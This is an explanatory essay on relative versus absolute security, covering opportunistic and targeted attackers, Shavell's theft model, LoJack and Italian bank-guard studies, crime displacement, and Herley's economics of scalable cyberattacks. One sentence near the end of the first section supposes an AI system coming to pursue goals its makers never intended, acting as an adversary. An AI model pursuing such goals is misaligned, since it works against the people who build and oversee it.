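# Opportunistic and Targeted Attackers: When Being Safer Than Your Neighbours Stops Protecting You

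## What does it mean to say that security is relative?

Relative security is the protection that a potential victim gets from being a less attractive target than others within the attacker's reach. A bicycle with a decent lock has relative security if the other bicycles in the rack have bad locks. Many thieves could cut the decent lock, but few will bother when easier bicycles are beside it. This protection disappears if a thief wants that particular bicycle. People who work in computer security often rely on this idea and mostly teach it with a joke.

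Two hikers meet a bear. One stops to put on running shoes, and the other points out that nobody can outrun a bear. The first replies that outrunning the other hiker is enough.

The joke about needing to outrun your companion rather than the bear dates back to at least 1906. O'Toole (2011), in *Modern Fable*, a post to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, quoted a Kentucky book from that year whose narrator tells a captain that he doubted he could outrun the bear but was sure he could outrun the captain. O'Toole also found a version about two physicists, probably from a 1983 publication of CERN, the European physics laboratory. By the late 1990s, the joke had become a security metaphor. Cuoq (2014), in *Bear-joke security is dead*, recalled first hearing it as a student at that time, and only ever hearing it used about security.

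SecurityWeek's *Bears, Hikers and Security Analogies* argues that a company's security need not be perfect as long as it is better than the next company's, because an attacker, like a bear chasing hikers, will go for the easier meal. Cisco's *Using machine learning to target threats* adds that this works only if the bear "just needs to eat".

### The burglar and the painting

The cryptographer and security writer Bruce Schneier has stated the serious version of the idea several times. Schneier (2007), in *Don't Look a Leopard in the Eye, and Other Security Advice*, a column for Wired, started from what safari guides tell tourists: stare down a lion, but never a leopard. The advice is worth having because animals repeat themselves. So do burglars, who look in the same dresser drawers in every house, and a householder can profit from that by hiding the jewellery somewhere odd and leaving some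 decoy cash in plain view. Measures of this kind mostly send the attacker elsewhere. If an alarm makes the burglar rob the house next door, Schneier counts that as a win for the owner of the alarm. (The neighbour may see it differently.)

Schneier then supposes that a priceless painting hangs in the living room and that the burglar knows about it. This burglar will not rob the house next door instead. He will work out how to defeat the alarm, force the owner at gunpoint to open the door, or pose as an air-conditioner repairman. Unlike an ordinary burglar, who looks for a house where his usual method works, he has already chosen the house and will look for a way into it.

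The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* uses the term "threat shifting" for the changes that adversaries make to get round a safeguard. They can wait, pick a less protected target, put in more resources, or change their method of attack. The painting thief won't switch targets but can still do the other three, so any defence has to hold against those.

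Some attackers fit neither the opportunistic nor the targeted type. Schneier's column ends with al-Qaida, which in his account cared little which target it hit and had no fixed method. Guarding one building against one kind of bomb does little against such a group, and he would rather spend the money on intelligence, investigation and emergency response.

Four years later, Schneier (2011) applied the distinction to computer networks in *Advanced Persistent Threat (APT)*. The industry uses that term for an intruder who keeps working at one chosen victim. An ordinary criminal, Schneier wrote, wants a thousand credit card numbers and does not mind whose they are, so security against that criminal is relative. An APT wants you, for whatever reason, so how you compare with your peers is irrelevant and "all that matters is whether you're secure enough to keep him out."

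In the joke, the hiker only has to outrun one other person, but in Schneier's 2011 post a network has to be more secure than "almost everyone else". The stricter condition makes sense, since criminals on the internet each have far more than one victim. How many others a defender must outdo depends on how many victims attackers take.

### Definitions

An *opportunistic attacker* wants a kind of gain and will take it from whichever victim offers the best return. A *targeted attacker* wants something from one particular victim and will not switch to another. A *substitute target* is another victim that would serve the attacker's purpose nearly as well, and opportunistic attackers usually have many. *Diversion*, which criminologists call displacement, is the movement of an attack from a protected target to a less protected one.

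A little arithmetic makes the difference exact. Let $G_i$ be what the attacker expects to gain from victim $i$, and $C_i$ what the attack costs in effort, money and risk of arrest. An opportunistic attacker with time for a single attack picks the victim with the largest $G_i - C_i$, provided it is above zero. Defender $j$ therefore escapes whenever some other victim $i$ has

$$G_i - C_i > G_j - C_j.$$

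This can hold even when $G_j$ is larger than $C_j$, so that attacking $j$ would be profitable. Suppose every house in a street contains £1,000 worth of goods and costs a burglar £300 in trouble and risk, except yours, where an alarm raises the cost to £400. Burgling your house would still bring in £600, but the burglar goes next door for £700. Relative security is protection from profitable attacks like this one, which don't happen because the attacker has a better target.

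For a targeted attacker, every gain except $G_j$ is zero or close to it, so the neighbours don't affect the decision, and the attack goes ahead if $G_j > C_j$. If the target is a painting worth a million pounds, the alarm's extra £100 of trouble won't change the attacker's decision.

*Absolute security* is how well a defence stands up to what the attacker can do, whatever other targets are like. It is still a comparison, but with the attacker instead of the neighbours, and it does not mean perfect security. Schneier (2014) argues in *Sony Made It Easy, but Any of Us Could Get Hacked* that a company's defences often do not exceed the attacker's skills. He reports that experts hired to break into networks as a test always get in. Even so, good defences may keep out a less skilled attacker completely, and they make the attack slower and riskier for a better one.

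Schneier has been consistently pessimistic about defending against attackers at the top end of the range. Schneier (2012), in *On Securing Potentially Dangerous Virology Research*, warned biologists that it is almost impossible to secure a network against a skilled and tenacious enough adversary. *What Bruce Schneier Learned from the Sony Breach* quotes him telling a conference audience that "we just don't know how to defend" against such people. In the terms used above, a defender can always raise $C_j$, but may not be able to raise it past $G_j$.

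### Focus is not skill

A targeted attacker need not be a spy agency, though Schneier's 2011 post can give that impression because he expected APT attackers to be better skilled and better funded than ordinary criminals, as well as more determined. Several commenters objected that most intrusions called APTs relied on old tricks, such as emails with malicious attachments, and were not advanced. A commenter called RobertT replied that a capable attacker will always try the simple ways in first, and that the label is really about focus.

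The UK National Cyber Security Centre's *Common cyber attacks* (2016) classifies attacks separately from the tools used in them. It sorts attacks into targeted and un-targeted, and tools into "commodity" ones that anyone can download and "bespoke" ones that take specialist knowledge to build. Attackers often use commodity tools first, whatever their ability.

Two months after Schneier's post, Steven Bellovin, a computer scientist at Columbia University, drew the distinction as a grid. *Types of Attack* (Bellovin, 2012) puts the attacker's skill on one axis and how strongly the attacker is targeting a particular victim on the other. Bellovin was unhappy with some of his labels and asked readers for better ones. The grid below takes its names from his lecture slides, *Thinking Security* (Bellovin, 2015), and the advice in each corner from the 2012 post.

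| | Low focus | High focus |
|---|---|---|
| **High skill** | Opportunistic hacks ("random hacks" in 2012). Turn off services you do not need, and install patches. | Advanced persistent threats. Use everything you have, and hope for luck. |
| **Low skill** | Joy hacks. Ordinary care will generally do. | Targeted attacks. Staff training and sound procedures help. |

People tend to forget the bottom right corner, whose attackers Bellovin calls "targetiers". His case study is Barry Ardolf of Blaine, Minnesota, who fell out with the family next door after they called the police about his behaviour. He spent weeks cracking their WiFi password, broke into their computers and tried to frame them for a string of crimes. According to the US Department of Justice's *Blaine man stops trial to plead guilty to hacking into neighbor's Internet* (2010), he pleaded guilty two days into his trial and admitted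 to posing as the neighbour in emails that threatened to kill the Vice President. He had also sent the neighbour's co-workers sexually explicit emails, one of them with child pornography, and a judge sentenced him to 18 years, as CBS News' *Man gets 18 yrs for WiFi hack, child porn frame* reported.

None of this required great skill, and an expert would presumably not have needed weeks. Bellovin notes that the family had prepared for opportunistic attackers but got a targeted one. It made no difference how many networks in the street were weaker. A defence only somewhat beyond Ardolf's ability would have kept him off the network, and absolute security against a weak attacker requires no more than that. It might not have stopped him altogether, because targeted attackers with little technical skill compensate in other ways. Another version of *Thinking Security* says they have considerable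 knowledge of the victim's systems and procedures, and sometimes inside access.

Other attackers are highly skilled but don't care whom they hit. Bellovin's example is the author of a worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, sometimes through "zero-day" flaws, which the software's maker does not yet know about. Writing one can take real skill, but its author is usually happy to infect any machine, since even a poorly connected computer can send some spam. Schneier's example is the group that broke into Home Depot, the American hardware chain, for a large database of card numbers. Any large retailer would have suited them, and he thinks better protection at Home Depot would have sent them to an easier target. Bellovin also says in his slides that skilled opportunists will switch targets, but only "if you're good enough".

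Schneier's 2014 version of the grid leaves out attackers with low skill and high focus, such as the Ardolfs. He describes most attacks as low in both skill and focus and calls them the background radiation of the internet. The Home Depot thieves combined high skill with low focus, and the people who broke into Sony Pictures that year were high in both. Schneier calls every unfocused attacker an opportunist, while Bellovin uses the word only for skilled ones. The definition given earlier follows Schneier because whether relative security works depends on whether the attacker will accept another victim. Against an attacker who won't, the attacker's skill determines how much absolute security the defender needs.

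Focus also varies by degree, which a two-column grid doesn't show. NIST rates an adversary's capability, intent and targeting on separate five-step scales. At the bottom of the targeting scale, the adversary may have no particular organisation in mind. At the top, the adversary persistently studies one organisation, down to named employees and suppliers. One step up from the bottom, the adversary picks a class of high-value organisations and looks for openings within it. An attacker who has chosen banks would accept another bank as a substitute but not a corner shop, so a bank can still gain from being safer than its rivals if there are enough of them.

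### Complaints about the bear

The joke has critics inside the profession, including the SecurityWeek columnist, who admits to having told it. The columnist now thinks it mostly wrong, chiefly because it has only one bear, while real defenders face many kinds of attacker at once. Some attackers will pass over an easier target if you have something they want more. Others are after you in particular, and being more secure than your neighbours makes no difference to them. The columnist guesses, without data, that about 80 percent of what security staff see on their screens is opportunistic or only moderately determined, which would explain why the joke so often seems to be good advice.

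SC Media's *APTs* repeats the divers' saying that you need only swim faster than your buddy to survive a shark. It then discusses RSA and Google, which were surely among the best-defended companies but were still breached.

Cuoq objected for a different reason, writing that there is a new bear in town and that it can take both hikers, with or without running shoes. A sniper ignores the slower hiker because he wants someone else, whereas Cuoq's bear has no need to choose between them. The NCSC describes something similar in un-targeted attacks, where the attacker goes after as many devices, services or users as possible at the same time. Cuoq's remedy was to stop comparing one potential victim's security with another's and write cryptographic software without the defects that let attackers in.

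None of these critics denies that some attackers move on when they meet a better defence. The open questions are which attackers will go elsewhere, how many easier victims there have to be, and what happens when an attacker has the means to attack everyone. The answers matter to anyone who owns something worth stealing, which now includes the companies that build the most capable AI models, because a rival who copied a model's files could run it. Some researchers also worry that an AI system might come to pursue goals its makers never intended, and it is not obvious that being safer than the neighbours would help against such an adversary.

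## Do thieves really go elsewhere when one target is better protected?

A burglar can avoid a house because of its alarm only if he knows about the alarm. If the owner has hidden it, the burglar is as likely to break in there as next door. Shavell (1991), in *Individual Precautions to Prevent Theft*, built an economic model of theft on this difference. He calls a precaution *observable* if a thief can see it before choosing a house, like iron bars on the windows, and *unobservable* if the thief finds it only once he is inside, like a safe.

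### Iron bars and safes

Shavell imagines many identical households, each choosing how much to spend on precautions, $x$. A thief who gets in takes an amount $s(x)$, which shrinks as $x$ grows because a thief who has to saw through bars has less time to steal. The probability that a thief enters is $p$. Each household wants to minimize the sum of its expected losses and its spending on precautions.

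A household that buys a safe cannot change $p$, because no thief knows about the safe. It minimises $p\,s(x) + x$ by spending until another pound of protection reduces its expected loss by only a pound. Shavell calls this reduction the *theft reduction effect*.

For visible precautions, he replaces $p$ with $p(x \mid x')$, the probability that a thief enters a household with precautions $x$ when every other household has precautions $x'$. If the neighbours stay as they are, adding to $x$ makes a break-in less likely. The household now minimises

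$$p(x \mid x')\,s(x) + x.$$

Bars therefore pay off in two ways. A thief who gets in takes less, and some thieves go to another house instead. Shavell calls the loss of thieves to other houses the *diversion effect*, and it is what relative security consists of. At the household's best choice, the last pound it spends brings back exactly a pound from the two effects together:

$$-p_1(x \mid x')\,s(x) - p(x \mid x')\,s'(x) = 1.$$

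Here $p_1$ is the rate at which the probability of a break-in changes as this household alone adds precautions, and $s'$ is the rate at which the haul changes. Both are negative, hence the minus signs. The term with $p_1$ is the diversion effect, and the term with $s'$ is the theft reduction effect. A safe is hidden, so its owner gets only the theft reduction effect, and in the model people therefore spend less on hidden protection than on visible protection.

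A household acting alone also ignores the *deterrence effect*. Thieves in the model keep stealing until the next house isn't worth the effort. If every household adds protection, every house yields less, so there is less theft overall. One household among thousands barely affects that total, so it has no reason to take deterrence into account. Households deciding together would count deterrence and ignore diversion, because thieves gain nothing by moving next door when every house has bars.

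People therefore buy fewer safes than they would agree on as a group. They may buy too many bars if diversion is larger than deterrence, or too few if deterrence is larger. In Shavell's example of too many, a household expects its bars to send almost any thief elsewhere, but bars on every house in town would only halve the chance of theft.

Here is an invented example of how this goes wrong. Suppose each house has a 10% chance each year of losing £1,000 to a burglar, and bars cost £70 a year. The first household to fit them pays £70 to avoid an expected loss of £100. If everyone fits them and the chance of burglary falls to 5%, each household pays £70 and still expects to lose £50, which leaves it £20 worse off than when nobody had bars. No household will take its bars down if being the only one without them would raise its risk above 12%, which it probably would.

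In judging what is best for society, Shavell treats stolen goods as a transfer and counts as waste only the money that victims spend on precautions and the effort that thieves put into stealing. By that standard, even households that act together spend too much, because they count keeping their property as a gain. A reader who thinks theft is a loss in its own right can instead judge spending by what is best for the households together, and the £20 is still wasted by that standard.

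### If thieves could see perfectly

In Shavell's main model, thieves target the house that looks least protected, but they sometimes misjudge how well houses are protected. A household slightly better protected than the rest is therefore only slightly less likely to be burgled.

In a footnote, Shavell considers thieves who make no mistakes. They would never enter a household that was even slightly better protected than its neighbours. If all households spend the same amount and there is still any chance of theft, each can escape it completely by spending slightly more, so they cannot settle at that level. They could settle only at a level so high that nobody steals at all. Even that may not last, because a household might do better to drop its precautions altogether than to keep paying for so many. In that case the model has no stable outcome.

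Shavell found these results unnatural, which is partly why he assumed that thieves see targets' protection imperfectly. In his model, the diversion effect grows without limit as thieves' errors approach zero and disappears as the errors become large. Relative security and the pressure to keep up with the neighbours are therefore both strongest where attackers can compare targets accurately.

Owners can also make a hidden precaution visible. Shavell's example is a sticker on a car window announcing an alarm. The sticker works as long as thieves believe that only cars with alarms carry it. If anyone can get the sticker, thieves soon learn to ignore it.

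### A hidden tracker and an advertised one

LoJack, a radio tracker for recovering stolen cars, comes close to a test of the model because thieves in Mexico could tell which cars had one, while thieves in the United States could not. The installer hides the device, which is about the size of a deck of cards, in the car. It sends no signal until the owner reports a theft and the operator switches it on remotely. Searchers then follow the signal.

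LoJack, an American car tracker, is hidden, so it does nothing to keep a thief away from the particular car that carries it. Any fall in the overall rate of car theft is therefore a benefit to other people. Ayres and Levitt (1998), in *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution*, found a sharp fall in car theft in central cities that had LoJack, a smaller one in the rest of the state, and hardly any change in other kinds of crime. *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area* (1997), a summary of the work by the National Bureau of Economic Research, reports that the rate of car theft had dropped by 50% in Boston since the device arrived, by 35% in Newark and by almost 20% in Los Angeles and Long Beach. Other things may have contributed to those declines. The estimated effect of the device itself is one fewer theft each year for every three trackers in a central city.

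A few trackers can have a large effect because professional thieves handle many cars. If one car in fifty has a tracker, a workshop that strips 100 stolen cars a year for parts has roughly an 87% chance of receiving at least one, which can lead the police there. NBER reports that the arrest rate was three times higher for stolen cars with LoJack, and that the device led to the break-up of 53 such workshops in Los Angeles alone.

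Ford signed an exclusive deal to fit LoJack trackers in selected models, free to the buyer, in four Mexican states that contain the country's two largest metropolitan areas, Mexico City and Guadalajara. The programme began with the Windstar minivan in the state of Jalisco in 2001 and later extended to nine models. Ford's dealers advertised it heavily, so a thief who knew a car's model and state would know about the tracker. In *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft*, Gonzalez-Navarro (2013) used insurers' records of individual thefts from 1999 to 2004, sorted by state, model and year of sale. If thieves moved to other states, thefts there would no longer show what happens without the programme. Gonzalez-Navarro therefore compared each group of cars with its own past, allowing for trends in each state, instead of using the usual comparison between the four states and the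 rest.

Theft risk for the cars with LoJack trackers fell by 48%, from about 247 thefts a year to 128. Insurers recorded a theft even if the owner got the car back, so thieves tried to steal about 119 fewer of these cars a year. Thefts of the same Ford models in states without LoJack rose by 52%, or about 22 cars a year, which is 18% of the thefts avoided in the LoJack states. The rise was concentrated in the closest third of the states without LoJack, within about 320 kilometres of the programme, where the risk for these models went up by 156%. Farther away, Gonzalez-Navarro found no clear change.

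Gonzalez-Navarro also found no clear rise in thefts of other models, whether in the LoJack states or outside them. Thieves who only wanted something to drive could have taken another car parked nearby. He thinks the demand came largely from the trade in stolen parts, and a Windstar door doesn't fit other makes. Buyers who could no longer get Windstars easily in Mexico City got them from a nearby state. The records list cars, not thieves, so the same thieves may have driven there or the buyers may have turned to local ones. The owner of a protected Ford was safer because unprotected Fords of the same model were a few hours away, while unprotected cars of other makes on the same street seem to have made no difference.

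The finding about other models is weaker than the one about the same models. His best estimate is that thefts of other models in the LoJack states fell by 298 a year, with a standard error of 236. That is still compatible with a rise of a hundred thefts, which would cancel most of the benefit. Convictions for theft in general also rose by about 10% in the LoJack states, though this could be chance and could as easily reflect the arrest of car thieves. So 18% is the share he could trace.

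Only 60% of owners renewed the tracking service after the free first year, but thieves couldn't tell which cars still had it. The reduction in theft risk was 51% in a car's first year and only slightly smaller, 44%, in its second. An advertised precaution keeps protecting all owners, including those who have dropped it, as long as thieves can't tell who has.

### Guards outside banks

Bank robbery was unusually common in Italy in the 2000s, when the average branch had a 7% chance of a robbery attempt each year. *The Race Between Deterrence and Displacement* (Maheshri and Mastrobuoni, 2019) uses records of every registered branch from 2000 to 2009, including its location, robbery attempts and security measures, such as whether it had a guard. The guards stood in uniform at the front during opening hours, so they were easy to see.

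Bank branches tend to hire guards where robbers are already active, which hides the guards' effect. When Maheshri and Mastrobuoni compared all branches with and without guards, they found almost no difference. They then divided Italy into squares and compared only branches within the same square, using progressively smaller squares. Once the squares were 25 kilometres across, guards appeared to lower the yearly risk of robbery by about four percentage points, and the estimate stayed near that down to 500 metres. They take this stability as a sign that differences between dangerous and quiet areas were no longer affecting the estimate. Their final estimate is that a guard cuts a branch's risk of robbery by 35 to 40%.

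More than half of that reduction turned up at other branches close by. An unguarded branch became roughly 20% more likely to be robbed when its neighbours took on guards, while branches that already had guards saw no rise. The effect appeared only in markets of less than a square kilometre. The evidence that robberies moved is weaker than the evidence that guards work. The estimate is only a little over twice its standard error in the preferred version, and it is no longer statistically significant if the years from 2008 on are dropped, though its size barely changes.

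Maheshri and Mastrobuoni cite Mastrobuoni's earlier finding from Milan that a robber who has held up a bank has a 90% chance of choosing another bank next time, though banks make up only a tenth of the businesses that robbers hit. A robber of other businesses turns to a bank less than 2% of the time. The neighbours that matter to a bank branch are therefore the other branches within a short walk, and an unguarded pharmacy next door gives it very little protection.

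Since robbers move only to unguarded branches, each bank's decision depends on the others'. A guard is worth more to a branch if its neighbours have guards, because their robbers would otherwise move to it. Maheshri and Mastrobuoni calculated the effect when a guard costs €40,000 a year. If no bank in a neighbourhood would lose more than €1.37 million in a robbery, they can all go without guards, and none will want to hire one alone. If every bank would lose more than €662,000, they can all have guards, and none will want to dismiss its own alone. Banks that would each lose €1 million could therefore all have guards or all have none, and the outcome may depend on which bank happened to hire first.

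Losses that large have to include much more than cash. In their simulation, an additional guard at first saves only about €1,000 a year in expected loot, though staff and customers may put a high value on feeling safe. They also simulated a law requiring a guard at every branch, which cut robberies by over 75% in nearly the whole country. This extrapolates far beyond the data, since only 8% of branches had guards on average in the years they studied, and nobody has observed what Italian bank robbers do when every branch has a guard.

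### How often does crime move?

Cars and banks may be unusual. Criminologists have argued about displacement for decades, mostly over police patrols, street lighting and better locks. In the encyclopedia entry *Displacement*, Andresen (2010) describes the strong assumptions behind the idea that crime always moves: that offenders need to commit a fixed amount of crime, are willing to change their habits, and have other suitable targets. Many offenders steal when they see an easy chance on a familiar route, and may not steal if that chance is gone. Andresen also reports that three reviews from the 1990s all concluded that displacement is not inevitable and is too small to be a reason against prevention, although some displacement occurred more often than not.

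*The Unintended Consequences of Crime Prevention Measures*, from CREST, a British centre that studies security threats, covers research up to March 2021. Of 69 studies that tried to measure displacement, 38 (55%) found signs of it. But crime sometimes falls in nearby places that got no extra protection, perhaps because offenders don't know exactly where the protection ends. Criminologists call this *diffusion of benefits*, and 30 of the 33 studies that looked for it found it. These counts don't show how much crime moved, and CREST warns that many of the studies had designs too weak to establish the cause.

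Reviews of hot-spots policing, in which police concentrate on small places with a lot of crime, find that less crime moves elsewhere. The College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales, describes two such reviews. One found a small overall diffusion of benefits to nearby areas, and only one of its studies showed statistically significant displacement. The other found that violent crime fell by 24% at the treated places compared with others, with no overall evidence of displacement or diffusion. For larger areas, *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits in large-scale geographic areas* reviewed 43 studies and found that displacement was uncommon.

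Andresen gives a reason to think that such studies miss some displacement. If police halve crime in a neighbourhood with ten crimes a month, the other five crimes might move to five surrounding neighbourhoods that each have about five a month. The displacement is total, but each of those neighbourhoods goes only from five crimes to six, which nobody can distinguish from ordinary variation. Researchers also tend to look only at the adjoining streets, while the offender's next-best place may be a car park across town. A study limited to nearby streets in Mexico City would have missed the Windstars that were stolen in the next state.

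The newest evidence comes from *Do Remote Workers Deter Neighborhood Crime?* (Matheson, McConnell and colleagues, 2026), which compared 6,837 neighbourhoods in England and Wales before and after the first Covid lockdown, according to the share of residents who could do their jobs from home. For each additional 9.5 percentage points in that share, burglary fell by 4% more, and the gap lasted for almost three years. In London, where the data included crime times, the whole effect occurred during weekday working hours. The effect was strongest among houses with driveways and weakest among flats. This fits the difference between visible protection, such as bars, and hidden protection, such as safes, because a burglar can see a car in a driveway but has more trouble telling whether anyone is home in a fourth-floor flat.

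Little of this burglary moved next door. Matheson and colleagues found some movement into neighbourhoods with few home workers, but only where the home-working areas beside them were themselves surrounded by more of the same. They explain this by burglars' reluctance to travel far, since most British burglaries happen within a five-minute drive of the burglar's home. They contrast burglary with crimes against banks and cars, where thieves who meet better protection have a few close substitutes and crime moves sharply to those. A burglar deterred from one neighbourhood could go to many others, commit a different crime or give up. As in Andresen's grid, some burglaries may have spread too thinly to detect. But the missing burglaries can't all have moved elsewhere in the country, because burglary in England and Wales is still 30% below its level before the lockdown.

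Some thieves go elsewhere when a target is better protected, but many don't. By the best estimates, 18% of the prevented thefts in Mexico and a little over half of those in Italy moved elsewhere, so protection still reduced theft overall in both cases. Thefts were most likely to move where thieves wanted a particular kind of item and could find another nearby. Distance hardly matters to attackers on the internet, and whether a victim is worth attacking depends instead on what an attack costs and how many victims it reaches.

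### The neighbours' bill

Legal scholars and economists usually hold that when an anti-theft device only sends the thief to another car, the loss moves to another owner and society is poorer by the price of the device, according to *"Eggshell" Victims, Private Precautions, and the Societal Benefits of Shifting Crime* (Mikos, 2006). When Mikos wrote, estimates of what Americans spent on private precautions ranged from $160 billion to $300 billion a year, more than all public spending on law enforcement in the country, so it matters how much of that spending only moves crime around.

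Burglar alarms may divert many burglaries to homes without alarms. Collett-Schmitt's 2008 doctoral dissertation, *Alarming Behavior*, found that burglary rates fell only slightly as more American homes had alarms. If alarms do deter burglars from the homes that have them, some of those burglars must be going to homes without them. The dissertation also found signs of diversion in the prices and market shares of home insurers, who pay when burglars turn to customers without alarms.

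Mikos himself thinks the usual view is too harsh. People differ in how much a crime hurts them. Someone who values a wedding ring far above its resale price loses more than the thief gains, and is more likely to buy a lock or a safe. If visible precautions push thieves from such people towards others who mind less, total harm can fall even when the number of thefts doesn't. He accepts that this can fail when people lack the money to protect themselves, and it is hard to see how it would help the owner of an old car who can't afford either the device or the loss of the car.

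Buyers also have little reason to choose the kind of protection that helps their neighbours. Ayres and Levitt estimated that people who install a hidden tracker get less than a tenth of its total benefit, and that in high-crime areas the benefit to society of one more tracker had been as much as 15 times its social cost. Because most of the benefit goes to strangers, too few people buy one. Gonzalez-Navarro notes that the advertised Mexican version reached more cars, but at the expense of Ford owners in other states. Ford gained no sales from it and cancelled the programme in 2006, after which LoJack's Mexican distributor began selling to anyone. Thieves could no longer tell from the model which cars had a tracker, and he expected the trackers to start helping other owners instead of harming them.

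Shavell suggests that governments could subsidise precautions that people underbuy and tax those that they overbuy. Maheshri and Mastrobuoni doubt that taxes would do much for banks, since a tax changes the price of a guard but doesn't determine whether neighbouring banks will have one. They favour rules that apply to all the banks in an area. The Netherlands has tried a similar rule for houses, requiring burglary-proof windows and doors in every new home since 1999. In *Does Regulation of Built-in Security Reduce Crime?*, van Ours and Vollaard found that this cut the yearly risk of burglary in new homes from 1.1% to 0.8%. Burglars also seemed to avoid the older, weaker houses right beside the new ones, but the study could not determine whether older homes as a whole suffered more burglaries as a result.

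## Why do most people on the internet escape attack?

Close to two billion people used the internet around 2010, and many of them neglected even basic precautions. A criminal could reach any of them without leaving home, yet only a small fraction seemed to become victims in a given year. Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, wrote a series of papers about this puzzle. In *When does Targeting make sense for an attacker?* (2013), he asks "Why isn't everyone hacked every day?" and suggests that the answer may lie in economics.

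### Too few attackers to go round

Computer security textbooks usually begin with one defender, Alice, and one attacker, Mallory. Mallory has a list of attacks and keeps trying them until one works, so Alice has to block them all.

This cannot be everyone's situation, as Herley (2014), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, pointed out. Even if the world had two million cybercriminals, about a third as many as it had software developers, users would outnumber them 1,000 to one. Most of the two billion Alices never meet a Mallory. The textbook model also implies that almost any single precaution is worthless, since failing to do everything amounts to doing nothing, and it gives no basis for ranking one threat above another. Herley accepts it where the stakes justify that much care. For criminals who want money, he replaces it with a profit condition:

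$$E\{G\} - C > 0.$$

Here $E\{G\}$ is the average gain per attack, counting the attacks that fail, and $C$ is the average cost, which includes finding the victim and turning the break-in into cash. This is the same comparison as the burglar's $G_i - C_i$, except that this attacker has to bear the cost before he knows the gain. Herley insists that $C$ is never zero. If it were, criminals would attack every target continuously, and there would be much more spam than there is.

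Turning a break-in into cash often costs criminals more than the break-in itself. Banks reverse fraudulent transfers when they discover them, so a thief with a stolen bank password needs a "money mule", a person (often unwitting) who receives the stolen money and sends it on in a form that the bank can't take back. Each mule can be used for only one or two transfers. Herley thinks the shortage of mules explains why stolen passwords reportedly sell for fractions of a penny per dollar in the account. Bank passwords are the best thing most people have to steal. By the estimates he cites, a network of hijacked computers that sent a third of the world's spam in 2010 earned its owners about $2.7 million. Criminals could buy infected machines for 10 to 18 cents each.

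### Attacks that cost almost nothing to repeat

Herley calls an attack *scalable* if its total cost hardly rises with the number of victims. Writing $C(N)$ for the cost of attacking $N$ people, this means

$$C(2N) \ll 2\,C(N).$$

Mass phishing, in which criminals send the same deceptive email to millions of people to get their passwords, is scalable. So are worms, and web pages that infect the browser of anyone who visits. All other attacks are non-scalable, meaning their cost grows in proportion to the number of victims.

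An attack is non-scalable if even one step requires attention to each victim. Reading passwords over people's shoulders, for example, means getting close to each person. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) uses the example of a customer whose bank password is the dog's name. Knowing a dog's name may occasionally open an account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the names are worth. Some frauds begin as one type and turn into the other. The "Nigerian" scam, in which the sender promises a share of a fortune in return for help moving it, starts with mass email, but somebody then has to correspond at length with each person who replies. Everybody sees the scalable attacks, though Herley says that only a minority of attack types are scalable.

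Herley's 2010 paper, *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, compares a scalable attacker, Carl, with a non-scalable one, Klara. Researchers had documented a spam campaign that sent 350 million emails and brought in $2,800. Suppose Carl runs that campaign and breaks even, so it also costs him $2,800. If Klara spends an hour on each victim and values her time at the minimum wage, she can attack 386 people for the same amount. Carl reaches about 900,000 times as many.

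Klara's attacks will succeed more often than Carl's, but probably not often enough to justify their extra cost. In one experiment, generic phishing emails fooled 16% of recipients and personalised ones fooled 72%, 4.5 times as many. Carl earns about $0.000008 per email, so a 4.5-fold improvement would justify spending less than three thousandths of a cent more on each one, and only a machine can personalise an email for that little.

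For the same outlay, Klara matches Carl only if

$$\frac{Y_n}{Y_s} \cdot \frac{V_n}{V_s} \geq \frac{N_s}{N_n},$$

where $N$ is the number of people each one attacks, $Y$ the share of attacks that succeed, and $V$ the average value taken from a successful one. The subscript $s$ stands for scalable and $n$ for non-scalable. If Carl reaches 100,000 times as many people and Klara succeeds 4.5 times as often, each of her victims must be worth about 22,000 times as much as his.

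Klara therefore needs a population in which a few people have nearly all the value, and she needs to be able to see who they are. If everyone has the same amount, or nobody can tell who has more, she is better off copying Carl. Wealth suits her because a few people hold most of it. Herley reckons that fewer than 2% of Americans are richer than the average, because a small number of fortunes pull the average up. Klara therefore ignores the other 98%, however careless they are. According to the paper, most users are safe mainly because they have little that is worth a stranger's time.

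### Finding one person in ten thousand

Wealth alone doesn't make someone a good victim. Anyone can look up the hundred richest people in the world, but robbing them is hard. In Herley's *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, published in 2012, a *viable* target is one that yields a profit when attacked, and the *density* $d$ is the share of the population that is viable. An attacker who cannot tell who is viable can still attack everyone, but this pays only if

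$$d > \frac{C}{G + C},$$

where $G$ is the net gain from a viable target and $C$ the loss on any other. With a density of 1%, each success has to cover 99 failures, so the gain must be 99 times the cost of an attack. Spam costs so little per message that it pays at almost any density, but an attack that takes an hour per person rarely will.

The attacker can instead look for signs that a person is viable, such as their address, job or employer. The 2014 paper calculates how good these signs must be. Suppose one person in 10,000 is viable and the attacker needs one success in every 20 attacks to make a profit. A population of ten million then has 1,000 viable people. Even if the signs pick out all of them, they must wrongly pick out no more than 19,000 of the other 9,999,000. The signs must therefore be about 500 times as common among viable people as among the rest. In general, if a share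 $d$ of people are viable and the attacker needs a share $T$ of attacks to succeed, the ratio is about $T/d$.

Mammograms give an idea of how demanding this is. By the figures Herley quotes, they are positive for 94% of women with breast cancer and 6.5% of women without it. That is a ratio of 14.5, after decades of research on millions of cases.

Signs that work well for finding a common type of victim are also nearly useless for finding a rare one. Herley considers signs that make an attacker 90% sure of a target when one person in 100 is viable. He calculates that the same signs give only a 0.09% chance when one person in 100,000 is viable, but he uses a shortcut formula that doesn't hold when the attacker is nearly certain. His full formula gives about 0.9%, which still means more than a hundred attacks for each success.

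Criminals also have trouble learning which signs identify a viable victim. They need many past victims to find out what viable people have in common, but they can't find victims efficiently until they know. Herley calls this a Catch-22. The problem is worst for rare types of victim, so some attacks that would work technically may never become profitable.

When the density of viable targets falls, the number of victims can fall by a much larger factor. In one of Herley's examples, a success gains nine times what a failure costs, and the attacker's signs rank a viable person above a non-viable one 90% of the time. If one person in ten is viable, the most profitable plan is to attack about 82% of the viable people and 18% of the rest. If only one in 100 is viable, the same attacker does best by attacking about a third of the viable people. In a population of a million, this tenfold drop in density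 cuts the number of successful attacks from about 82,000 to 3,400, a factor of 24.

This also answers the question in the title of the 2012 paper. The Nigerian scammer can't tell who is gullible, and every reply from a sceptic who backs out later wastes hours of his time. So he writes a letter so absurd that only the most gullible people answer it, which identifies them for him.

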